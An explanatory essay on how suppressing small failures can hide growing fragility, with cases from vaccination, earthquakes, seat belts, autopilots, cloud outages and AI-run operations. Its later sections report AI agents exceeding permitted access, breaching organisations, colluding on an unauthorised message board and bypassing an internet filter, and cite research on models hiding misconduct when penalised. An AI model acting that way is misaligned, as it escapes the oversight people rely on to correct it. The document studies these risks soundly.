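At 95%, the number of susceptible people levels off at about 3,000, because the oldest die as fast as new susceptible people are born. At 80%, the town has 15 quiet years and then faces an epidemic. The programme still prevents four fifths of infections in the long run, because it leaves only 200 new people a year for the virus to infect. In McLean and Anderson's simulations, every programme reduced total deaths.

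In Muyinga, a rural part of Burundi, measles vaccination began with a mass campaign in 1981, and a large epidemic followed in 1988–89. Corey and Noymer reproduced this sequence in a model that started two years before vaccination, and the delayed epidemic was its highest peak. Vaccination can make the worst outbreak larger even as it reduces the total number of cases. In the model, an epidemic came within 15 years when fewer than 80% of children became immune, and preventing epidemics permanently required immunity in more than 90%.

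Catch-up campaigns, which vaccinate every child in a wide age range, can immunize the growing number of susceptible children before an epidemic starts. In one model, these campaigns controlled measles even when routine vaccination immunized only about half of children. Longer gaps between campaigns required wider age ranges. The model leaves out infected people arriving from neighbouring districts, so it may overestimate how long periods with few cases last.

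Officials may also overestimate immunity during a honeymoon period. *Introduction of rubella-containing-vaccine to Madagascar* (2016) treated a decade with very few reported measles cases as support for official estimates of reasonably high vaccination coverage. An epidemic that began there in 2018 infected more than 100,000 people. WHO and UNICEF estimated that coverage in 2017 was 58%. Even accurate national figures can hide local gaps. *A Measles Epidemic Threshold in a Highly Vaccinated Population* (Wallinga, Heijne and Kretzschmar, 2005) considers how areas of low coverage could allow major outbreaks in a country where most people are immune.

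Too little rubella vaccination can do more harm than none. The disease is mild in children, but infection early in pregnancy can severely damage the fetus. Greece vaccinated infants against rubella from about 1975, but coverage stayed below 50% during the 1980s. The virus circulated less, so more unvaccinated girls grew up without catching it. Takis Panagiotopoulos and colleagues reported in 1999 that an epidemic in 1993 led to 25 confirmed cases of congenital rubella, probably the country's largest such outbreak since 1950.

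### Infections after COVID-19 restrictions

School closures, masks and travel limits during the COVID-19 pandemic prevented many other infections, but they gave nobody immunity. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections in infants, almost disappeared in many countries and then returned out of season. *Differential impact of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions on the epidemiological dynamics* notes that simple models can explain this by a build-up of children who had never had RSV. Researchers often call the idea immunity debt.

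Some of the cases in the rebound had been postponed. RSV was scarce in England in the winter of 2020–21, surged the following summer and was less common than usual the next winter, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24*. Anyone who looked only at the summer would have concluded that the restrictions had made RSV worse.

The size of the rebound also fits the explanation. *Epidemiology and co-infection networks of pediatric respiratory pathogens in eastern China* cites a study of more than 25 European children's emergency departments, in which larger falls in respiratory infections preceded larger increases. But people also mixed more once the restrictions ended. Viruses can also interfere with each other's spread, which *Epidemiological characteristics and seasonal dynamics of six respiratory pathogens in children* suggests is one reason some infections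 returned sooner than others.

Measles cases in Saudi Arabia rose by more in 2023 than postponed infections would explain. *Measles in the Post-COVID Era* reports an average of 19.7 cases per million people a year in 2015–2019, almost none in 2020–2021 and 67.8 in 2023. The country had at most about 39 fewer cases per million than usual over 2020–2021, but 48 more than usual in 2023 alone. Foreign pilgrims, whom the country had kept out in 2020 and 2021, may have brought in some of the extra infections.

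Blocking infections can still be worthwhile if it delays them until another measure can make people less susceptible. People who avoided COVID-19 in 2020 could get a vaccine before their first infection.

### Why small earthquakes do not prevent large ones

Small earthquakes do not prevent large ones, according to *Earthquake Facts & Earthquake Fantasy* by the US Geological Survey (USGS). Every earthquake releases some of the strain that builds up along a fault as the plates on either side move, but small ones release far too little energy.

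Each step of magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so it would take about 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 6 to release the energy of one of magnitude 8. In *Earthquake Facts and Statistics*, USGS counts about 134 earthquakes worldwide each year with magnitudes from 6 to 6.9, and one of magnitude 8 or more.

For every earthquake of magnitude 6, there are about 10 of magnitude 5, 100 of magnitude 4 and 1,000 of magnitude 3. By the USGS energy figures, these 1,110 smaller earthquakes together release only about 44% as much energy as the magnitude 6 earthquake.

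The textbook page *Can Earthquakes Be Controlled?* makes a similar comparison using fault movement. A typical magnitude 8 earthquake shifts about 10,000 square kilometres of fault by 5 metres, and matching that would take a million magnitude 4 earthquakes. The two sides of the San Andreas Fault in California move past each other by about 46 millimetres a year, so 5 metres accumulate in roughly 109 years. Releasing that movement through magnitude 4 earthquakes would require about 25 a day throughout that period.

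Engineers could not choose the size of an earthquake they set off. USGS explains in *Can we use explosives to cause small earthquakes* that small and large earthquakes start in the same way. Injecting fluid underground can make an earthquake happen sooner, but that earthquake may be damaging. In the central and eastern United States, where companies inject wastewater from oil and gas production into deep wells, earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more rose from an average of 21 a year in 1973–2008 to 659 in 2014. Some of the larger ones caused damage.

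Hanks (1992), in *Small earthquakes, tectonic forces*, argued that small earthquakes are as important as larger ones in redistributing the forces on faults. In California, 5 to 10% of earthquakes are followed by a larger one within a week, so a small earthquake is a reason for more concern in the short term. Some parts of the San Andreas Fault avoid a large build-up of strain by creeping continuously. Engineers cannot make the other parts creep, but they can make buildings stronger, which reduces the damage without changing the strain.

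### Seat belts and careless driving

A safety measure can also fail because people respond to it by taking more risks. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman made this argument about American car safety rules, including a requirement for seat belts in new cars. He judged the evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the rules took effect. He claimed that this had cancelled the rules' benefit, partly because more pedestrians and others outside cars died.

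The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with his theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people are willing to accept a fixed level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it, as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. If he were right, seat belts and airbags could not lower the death rate for long unless people also wanted to take less risk.

Later studies mostly found a smaller response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the protection from the safety devices greatly outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no such effect.

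Drivers are more likely to wear seat belts in dangerous conditions, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) dealt with this problem, found in some earlier research, by studying changes in belt use that followed new laws in the American states between 1983 and 1997. Belt use reduced deaths among people in cars. It had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who get no protection from belts but would be in more danger if belts made drivers careless.

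"The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities" (2003) estimated that raising US seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the official estimate of 5,536. Extra risk-taking by belted drivers could explain part of the difference. But traffic accidents killed about 5,000 people outside cars each year, and that number would have had to rise by at least 30% to cancel the gain.

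In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) extended the records to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no significant effect on deaths outside cars. A few alternative calculations showed more deaths outside cars, so drivers may still respond to the laws by driving slightly less carefully.

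Drivers may respond more to other safety features. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes in Formula One racing between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, though racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to respond to extra safety by driving faster. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests had found some offsetting response but had used national or state totals. Their study of individual drivers found that airbags and antilock brakes did not significantly reduce collisions or injuries.

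Peltzman called his 1975 research "primitive" in an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He said that his critics accept that people respond to safety rules and disagree only about how much.

### Four questions for other cases

Vaccines, earthquakes and seat belts suggest four questions to ask before concluding that preventing small failures is dangerous:

1. Does fragility accumulate while small failures are absent?
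2. Would the small failures have removed a meaningful part of it?
3. Does the measure only block failures, or does it also drain the fragility?
4. Do people respond by taking more risk, and is their response large enough to cancel the gain?

Seat belts show why the last question matters even when nothing accumulates. If Wilde had been right, seat belt laws would have saved no lives, even at first. The answers can also differ within one field. Fuel matters less in California's shrubland than in dry pine forests, and deposit insurance does less harm where bank supervision is strong.

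Some of these questions may have no measurable answer. Blood tests can show how many people are immune to measles, but nobody can reliably count the citizens who would join a revolt. An analyst can sometimes calculate how large a harmful response would have to be to cancel the gain, as with the 30% rise in deaths outside cars, and then judge whether one that large is plausible. This requires an estimate of the gain, which is hardest to get when the failure is very rare.

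## Automation that hides faults until it reaches its limit

Automatic control systems compensate for many small faults before anyone notices them. Meanwhile, the system may become more fragile as the underlying faults get worse and the people who would have to take over get out of practice.

### The tasks left for the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described both problems in process industries such as chemical manufacturing. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators still have to watch the automatic system, take over when it fails, and do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.

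Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Taking over from a computer requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while someone out of practice tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for this, and usually something has already gone wrong.

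Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. She also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects until nobody can control it. She therefore argued that automatic systems should monitor for unusual changes and fail obviously.

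### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board lost power in its outermost right engine at 41,000 feet. The airline's manual did not class this as an emergency. The same engine had lost power on two flights in the previous four days, and both times the crew had restarted it at a lower altitude.

With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, which the autopilot could not move. It used the roll controls on the wings instead, which also turned the control wheel in the cockpit to the left. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives these readings from the flight recorder:

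| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For over a minute, the autopilot turned the wheel further while the aircraft stayed almost level. After the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft rolled to 64° right in 67 seconds. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. His hands were not on the wheel, and he did not regularly check its position.

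At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled all the way over and fell about 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The pilots were disoriented in cloud and thought their attitude instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon, and landed in San Francisco with parts of the tail missing. Two people were seriously injured.

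The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause, because the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The captain had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training but had never had one in the air, so this was the kind of rare case that Bainbridge had in mind. However, the instruments had shown the aircraft banking to the right for nearly a minute before the captain disconnected the autopilot, so he could have prevented the accident by checking them.

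### Compensation that runs out

The safety researcher David Woods calls this pattern decompensation, a term doctors use when a weakened heart can no longer compensate. At first, a control system offsets a growing disturbance and everything looks normal. When it has no capacity left, control collapses suddenly. In 2006 Woods and the physician Richard Cook argued that the best warning is how hard the system is working compared with the most it can do. A human copilot would probably have given that warning by telling the other pilot that the wheel had to be held far to the left.

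Suppose a boat has a leak that starts at 1 litre an hour and grows by 1 litre an hour each day, and a pump that can remove 20 litres an hour. The floor stays dry for 20 days, and then water starts to rise. An owner who checks only the floor gets no warning, but one who checks the pump would find it running for about 1 hour on the first day, 12 hours on the tenth and all day on the twentieth.

The pump is a blocking measure because it keeps the floor dry without repairing the leak. But it doesn't make the leak worse, and it gives the owner 20 days to repair the leak. The pump does harm only if the owner would have repaired the leak after seeing a wet floor but does nothing because the floor is dry.

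### Overloads that outlast their cause

Computer systems can also depend on features that hide how little capacity they have. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes failures in which an overload sustains itself after its trigger is gone, and finds that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable.

Suppose a website receives 1,000 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 900 of them. The other 100 go to a database that can serve 300 a second. Then a brief restart empties the cache, and all 1,000 requests reach the database.

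The queue grows by 700 requests every second. After three seconds, 2,100 requests are waiting, and a new one will take seven seconds to reach the front. If the website times out each request after five seconds and discards late answers, the database soon spends all its time on expired requests. No new answers reach the cache, so the load on the database does not fall, and people who reload the page add to it. The outage continues until engineers turn away most visitors, which lets the database catch up and the cache refill.

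The danger grows with traffic, just as the danger of a levee failing grows when people build more houses behind it. With the cache working, traffic could rise to 3,000 requests a second before the database reached its limit. Losing the cache would then send the database ten times the traffic it could handle.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, a few of them uncertain because the reports lacked detail. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business in a decade were metastable failures. In more than half of the 21, automatic retries kept the overload going. Retrying a failed request helps with a momentary fault, but it adds work to a system that is already overloaded. Engineers often had to reduce the load before the system could recover.

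Engineers can look for this danger before a failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. In the example, the database becomes overloaded if the cache handles less than 70% of requests, so engineers should know how long the cache takes to refill and whether the database can cope until then.

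### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage of about fourteen and a half hours at its data centres in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes it to a flaw in the automation that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service. Computers use DNS to look up the numerical address for a domain name.

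A program called the Planner regularly produces new plans for which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the service can survive the loss of one copy. The failure occurred in four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up process to delete old ones.
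3. The delayed Enactor replaced the newer plan with its old one, because its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address for the service.

Deleting the active plan also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. Staff found the problem within 50 minutes and finished restoring the records about two and a half hours after the outage began.

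By then the failure had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual servers. An EC2 program controls each physical machine through a lease, which it renews using DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage, so EC2 could not start new virtual servers on those machines. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. Engineers had no established procedure for it. They limited new work and restarted parts of the system, finishing three hours after DynamoDB had recovered.

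A backlog of network settings then left some new servers without working connections. Automatic health checks sometimes failed on healthy equipment, so the system repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back. Engineers stopped this by turning off part of the automation. Outside Amazon, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

The AWS incident is good evidence that automatic repairs can conflict and spread a failure. It is weaker evidence that they hide a worsening condition, because AWS describes a rare timing error and reports no problem that had been growing unnoticed. The company turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

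### Endoscopists after working with AI

A Polish study tested whether doctors do worse without AI once they are used to having it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

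| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. This explanation seems more likely than a loss of skill within three months, because the doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience.

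But the study had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI, so something other than AI may explain the result. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, an omission that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important.

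Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if they had simply had an unusually good three months. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. An editorial on a different study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

### What the automation prevented

Accidents and outages are a poor guide to the average effect of automation, because investigators rarely examine the faults it corrects successfully. The crew of Flight 006 used the autopilot again on the way to San Francisco, and it worked properly until they disconnected it at 2,500 feet. Flying also became much safer over the decades as airlines automated more of it, though other changes helped too.

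A cache like the one in the example lets a database support ten times as many requests. Services such as DynamoDB each have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and automation updates them when equipment fails or new capacity becomes available. AWS promises public reports on failures that affect many customers, so the public record contains little information about the faults that its programs repair.

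The evidence about colonoscopy is better. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors' exposure to AI may have lowered the detection rate without AI in some trials, which would exaggerate the benefit. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without examining how each trial was designed.

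If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off, it improves the overall rate as long as doctors use it in more than 43% of examinations. The Polish doctors, however, found no more adenomas with AI than they had before its introduction. It is also uncertain how much the extra detection reduces cancer. In its 2025 guideline, the American Gastroenterological Association therefore made no recommendation for or against using AI.

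## Whether AI-run operations could hide growing fragility

An AI system that runs a data centre, a power network or a bank's payments could correct most faults before customers notice them. Managers might conclude from the lack of visible faults that the system is safe, and cut spare capacity, staff or checks. These cuts would raise the chance of a large failure without anyone noticing, as would any underlying faults that the AI had worked around instead of repairing.

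This hypothesis has three steps: visible faults become rarer, people respond by giving up protection, and large failures become more likely as a result. The evidence so far comes mostly from finance and covers individual steps, not the whole sequence.

### A shrinking reserve

Imagine an electricity company that forecasts each year's peak demand and keeps a reserve in case the forecast is too low. Its forecast errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5% of capacity. The company hands its daily operations to an AI system, and routine faults fall from 100 a year to 10. Over several years, managers reduce the reserve from 20% of capacity to 8%.

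| Reserve (% of capacity) | Yearly chance that demand exceeds it | Average wait for a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.003% | 32,000 years |
| 16 | 0.07% | 1,500 years |
| 12 | 0.8% | 120 years |
| 8 | 5.5% | 18 years |

Even with a reserve of 8%, the company has a 57% chance of going ten years without a shortfall. Throughout, its records show 90% fewer faults than before, although its yearly risk of a shortfall is about 1,700 times as high.

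Total damage does not necessarily rise. If each routine fault costs 1 unit, the AI saves 90 units a year. A shortfall would have to cost more than about 1,640 units to cancel that saving, not counting the money saved on the reserve.

The managers may also be right to cut the reserve. If the AI reduced the standard deviation from 5% to 2% by forecasting better, a reserve of 8% would be as safe as 20% used to be. But counting routine faults would not show them whether this has happened.

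The bell curve does not suit every hazard either. If shocks had a heavy tail, with shocks twice as large being a quarter as common, the same cut would raise the risk only about sixfold. The original reserve would also have been much less safe than it appears in the table.

Managers of AI-run systems may behave this way, but that is a conjecture based on how people have responded to levees and calm markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) says only that relying heavily on AI for risk decisions could "in principle" leave banks less prepared for a sudden need for cash.

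According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the 196 British financial firms surveyed rated many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. A tested exit plan is a kind of reserve, but the survey does not show that success with AI led firms to give up such plans, because they may never have had them.

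Human checks may become rarer because AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, do too much for people to review. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that involving a person in every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

### Repairs that nobody records

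An AI system that restarts a failing program or routes data around a damaged cable immediately removes the symptom. If nobody learns that it did so, the underlying fault can get worse.

Suppose a data centre has 100 faults a month and its AI corrects 99% of them, so staff see one. Five years later the equipment has deteriorated and there are 1,000 faults a month, but the AI has improved and corrects 99.9%. Staff still see one fault a month. If the AI then stops working for a day, they face about 33 faults. The same outage five years earlier would have left them with about 3.

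Investigators have observed this kind of masking in older automation, such as the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006. Ecologists have also modelled it in managed ecosystems, where smoothing out fluctuations can hide the fact that an ecosystem is recovering more slowly. Whether it happens in modern AI systems remains conjecture. Software can easily keep a record of its repairs, so the risk depends largely on whether companies require one and whether anyone reads it.

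Existing reporting rules might miss such repairs. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority will extend its rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. A firm might reasonably decide that a fault its AI corrected within a second was not significant, even if the AI corrected a thousand similar faults that month.

### Many firms using the same models

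Shared AI models could make small failures rarer and large ones worse even if no manager becomes careless. Suppose ten banks each use an AI model that has a 2% chance of making a serious error in any year.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks affected in 50 years | 10 | 10 |
| Typical event | One bank, every five years or so | All ten banks, once in 50 years |
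| Chance of ten years with no errors | 13% | 82% |

The average number of errors is the same, but with a shared model they all happen at once, usually after a long quiet period. Ten failures at once may also do far more harm than ten separate ones, because the other banks cannot take over the lending.

According to the Bank of England, if many firms use AI models built on the same flawed component or data, they could all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply, as lenders did before the 2008 crisis. The Bank also says that in financial markets, similar models could lead firms to hold similar investments and sell them at the same time.

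Firms already depend on the same suppliers. In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. The three largest AI model suppliers accounted for 54% of firms' reported relationships with model suppliers, and the three largest cloud companies accounted for 79% of those with cloud companies, according to Lewis Silkin. The detailed findings come from 105 firms and may not represent the whole industry.

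There is much less evidence that shared models have destabilized markets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reported little sign of it in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that trading volume and the variability of share returns were associated with ChatGPT outages. This suggests that many traders use ChatGPT, but not that they use it to make the same trades.

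The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in 2024 that AI will probably smooth out everyday market fluctuations but cause more extreme ones. They also expect that crises that once unfolded over days or weeks will take only minutes or hours. Their argument is theoretical, but there is some evidence of a similar pattern in older forms of computerized trading.

In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF examined the prices of 235 shares between 2007 and 2024. Sudden jumps in the price of a single share became rarer, and algorithmic trading may have helped by making shares easier to buy and sell. The IMF also cites research on the US government bond market, where computerized trading made buying and selling much easier overall but may have led to rare, extreme episodes in which trading dried up.

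Firms often program their trading algorithms to reduce risk or switch off when prices move unusually. Like the risk limits that force banks to sell, this protects each firm but can remove many buyers at once. Most of these algorithms are simpler than today's advanced AI. The IMF found that three AI-driven funds traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, but all such funds together held less than $1 billion even in 2024, too little to move the market.

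Requiring firms to use different models might not solve the problem. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), industry members warn that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could cause firms to fail together even if their models differ. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the bank is running simulations to see whether AI agents would sell together during market stress.

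### Training against visible faults

Developers train AI systems partly by penalizing the faults that tests or reviewers catch. Suppose a system has 100 faults and tests can catch 90 of them. If training removes 81 of those, 9 detectable faults and 10 hidden ones remain. Hidden faults now make up 53% of the total, up from 10%, although their number hasn't changed.

If training only removes visible faults, it acts as a filter, like fire crews putting out the mild fires, and the system is safer than it was. Training makes hidden faults more common only if it turns visible ones into hidden ones. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalizing a model for visible signs of misconduct can lead it to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. This effect has been observed in experiments, but the idea that it makes AI-run operations more fragile is still a conjecture.

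Test results can mislead managers even without concealment. In the example, visible faults have fallen by 90%, but total faults have fallen by only 81%. If the hidden faults are the most dangerous, the risk of a disaster may hardly have changed.

### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

Two theories of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity or its long-term prospects, also describe AI dangers that build up slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the main systems of society, such as the economy and the state, as AI takes over more of the work. This could happen through ordinary incentives, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or open hostility from AI.

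Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could run an economy smoothly, with ample reserves, and still leave people with no say in it. They see that loss of influence as the harm itself, so their argument does not depend on AI hiding faults. Under the hidden-fragility hypothesis, losing influence matters mainly because people may be unable to step in when the AI fails.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms from AI add up until they pass a critical threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the accumulative kind as a series of less severe disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

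In Kasirzadeh's account, small failures cause the damage, so preventing them should help. The hypothesis about hidden fragility is nearly the reverse, because in it the absence of small failures misleads people. Both could be true of different systems, but evidence that minor AI harms are accumulating would not support the claim that AI is hiding them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both theories, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Hidden fragility doesn't require such progress, so the electricity company in the example would be just as exposed if its AI never improved again.

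### How AI could make danger easier to see

A technician who frees a sticking valve may never mention it, but software can record every correction and the conditions at the time. AI could search millions of records for a fault that is slowly becoming more common. It could also rehearse rare failures in simulations every night, while a human crew might practise them once a year. Airlines already learn from routine flights without waiting for crashes.

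The IMF also thinks AI could make markets safer by improving risk management and monitoring. AI-driven trading programs might work in a wider range of conditions than older ones and so be less likely to withdraw in a crisis. The Bank of England adds that firms that use their data better may be surprised less often by falling prices and so have less need to sell in a hurry.

Records help only if somebody acts on them. Officials failed to act on the software's warnings before the collision near Reagan National Airport. An AI system that reports every weak signal could also produce too many false alarms.

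Financial firms have been cautious about giving AI control. In the British survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve decisions about customers, execute trades or start payments. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, sent to Parliament in April 2026, the Bank of England judged that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a risk to the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

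If the hypothesis is right, this caution will fade after several years without visible trouble, so the survey is better evidence about the present danger than about the hypothesis.

### The agent incidents of July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

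Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Both companies then cut back some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

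On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that training run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models.

These events were public and embarrassing, and they led to more caution. They count against the idea that AI failures will stay hidden until a disaster, or that companies will always respond to them by carrying on. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) cites recent incidents as further evidence that both single agents and groups of them are hard to control.

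But the incidents are a poor test of the whole hypothesis, which concerns AI that removes faults from a service people depend on. These agents were being tested or trained, and they caused problems instead of preventing them. The known failures also can't tell us how many others went unnoticed. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The companies' response shows only how they react to serious incidents, not what they would do after five years without one.

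### What to measure

Researchers could test the hypothesis without waiting for a disaster by tracking the protection that remains and how hard the AI is working.

| Measurement | What the hypothesis predicts as visible faults fall |
|---|---|
| Reserve, divided by the typical size of recent shocks | It shrinks |
| Automatic corrections each month, adjusted for the amount of work | They increase |
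| Time staff take to restore service with the AI switched off | It lengthens |
| Errors that different firms' models share when given the same unusual cases | They become more common |

The first measurement would show whether a cut was justified or dangerous. In the electricity example, the reserve was originally four times the standard deviation of the forecast errors. After a cut to 8% of capacity, the reserve would be only 1.6 times the standard deviation if the errors stayed the same, but still four times if better forecasts had reduced the standard deviation to 2% of capacity.

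A rise in automatic corrections could mean that the equipment is deteriorating, but it may also mean that a better AI is finding and repairing faults that nobody used to notice. Engineers would need to inspect some of the equipment themselves to see whether it was getting worse.

Drills with the AI switched off could show whether staff have lost the skills they need to take over. If staff succeed in 60 drills in a row, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on their failure rate under similar conditions. Drills at quiet times would reveal little about how staff would handle a crisis, and drills at busy times could cause an outage, so much of this testing would have to be done in simulators.

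Researchers would also need a comparison group to find out whether AI caused any decline. A company with many similar sites could introduce the AI at a randomly chosen group of them first, then compare their reserves and drill results with those of the other sites over several years. If visible faults fell at the AI-run sites while their reserves and drill results stayed level with those of the other sites, the hypothesis would have failed at that company.

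Financial authorities do not yet measure most of this. Fewer than half of the 28 respondents to the Financial Stability Board's survey of authorities in early 2025 collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. The Board found no direct measure of how firms' AI models interact, and suggested substitutes such as counting the institutions that use each popular model and asking how much autonomy the models have. Authorities could use these to see whether firms are becoming more dependent on the same AI, but not whether firms have kept enough in reserve to cope if it fails.
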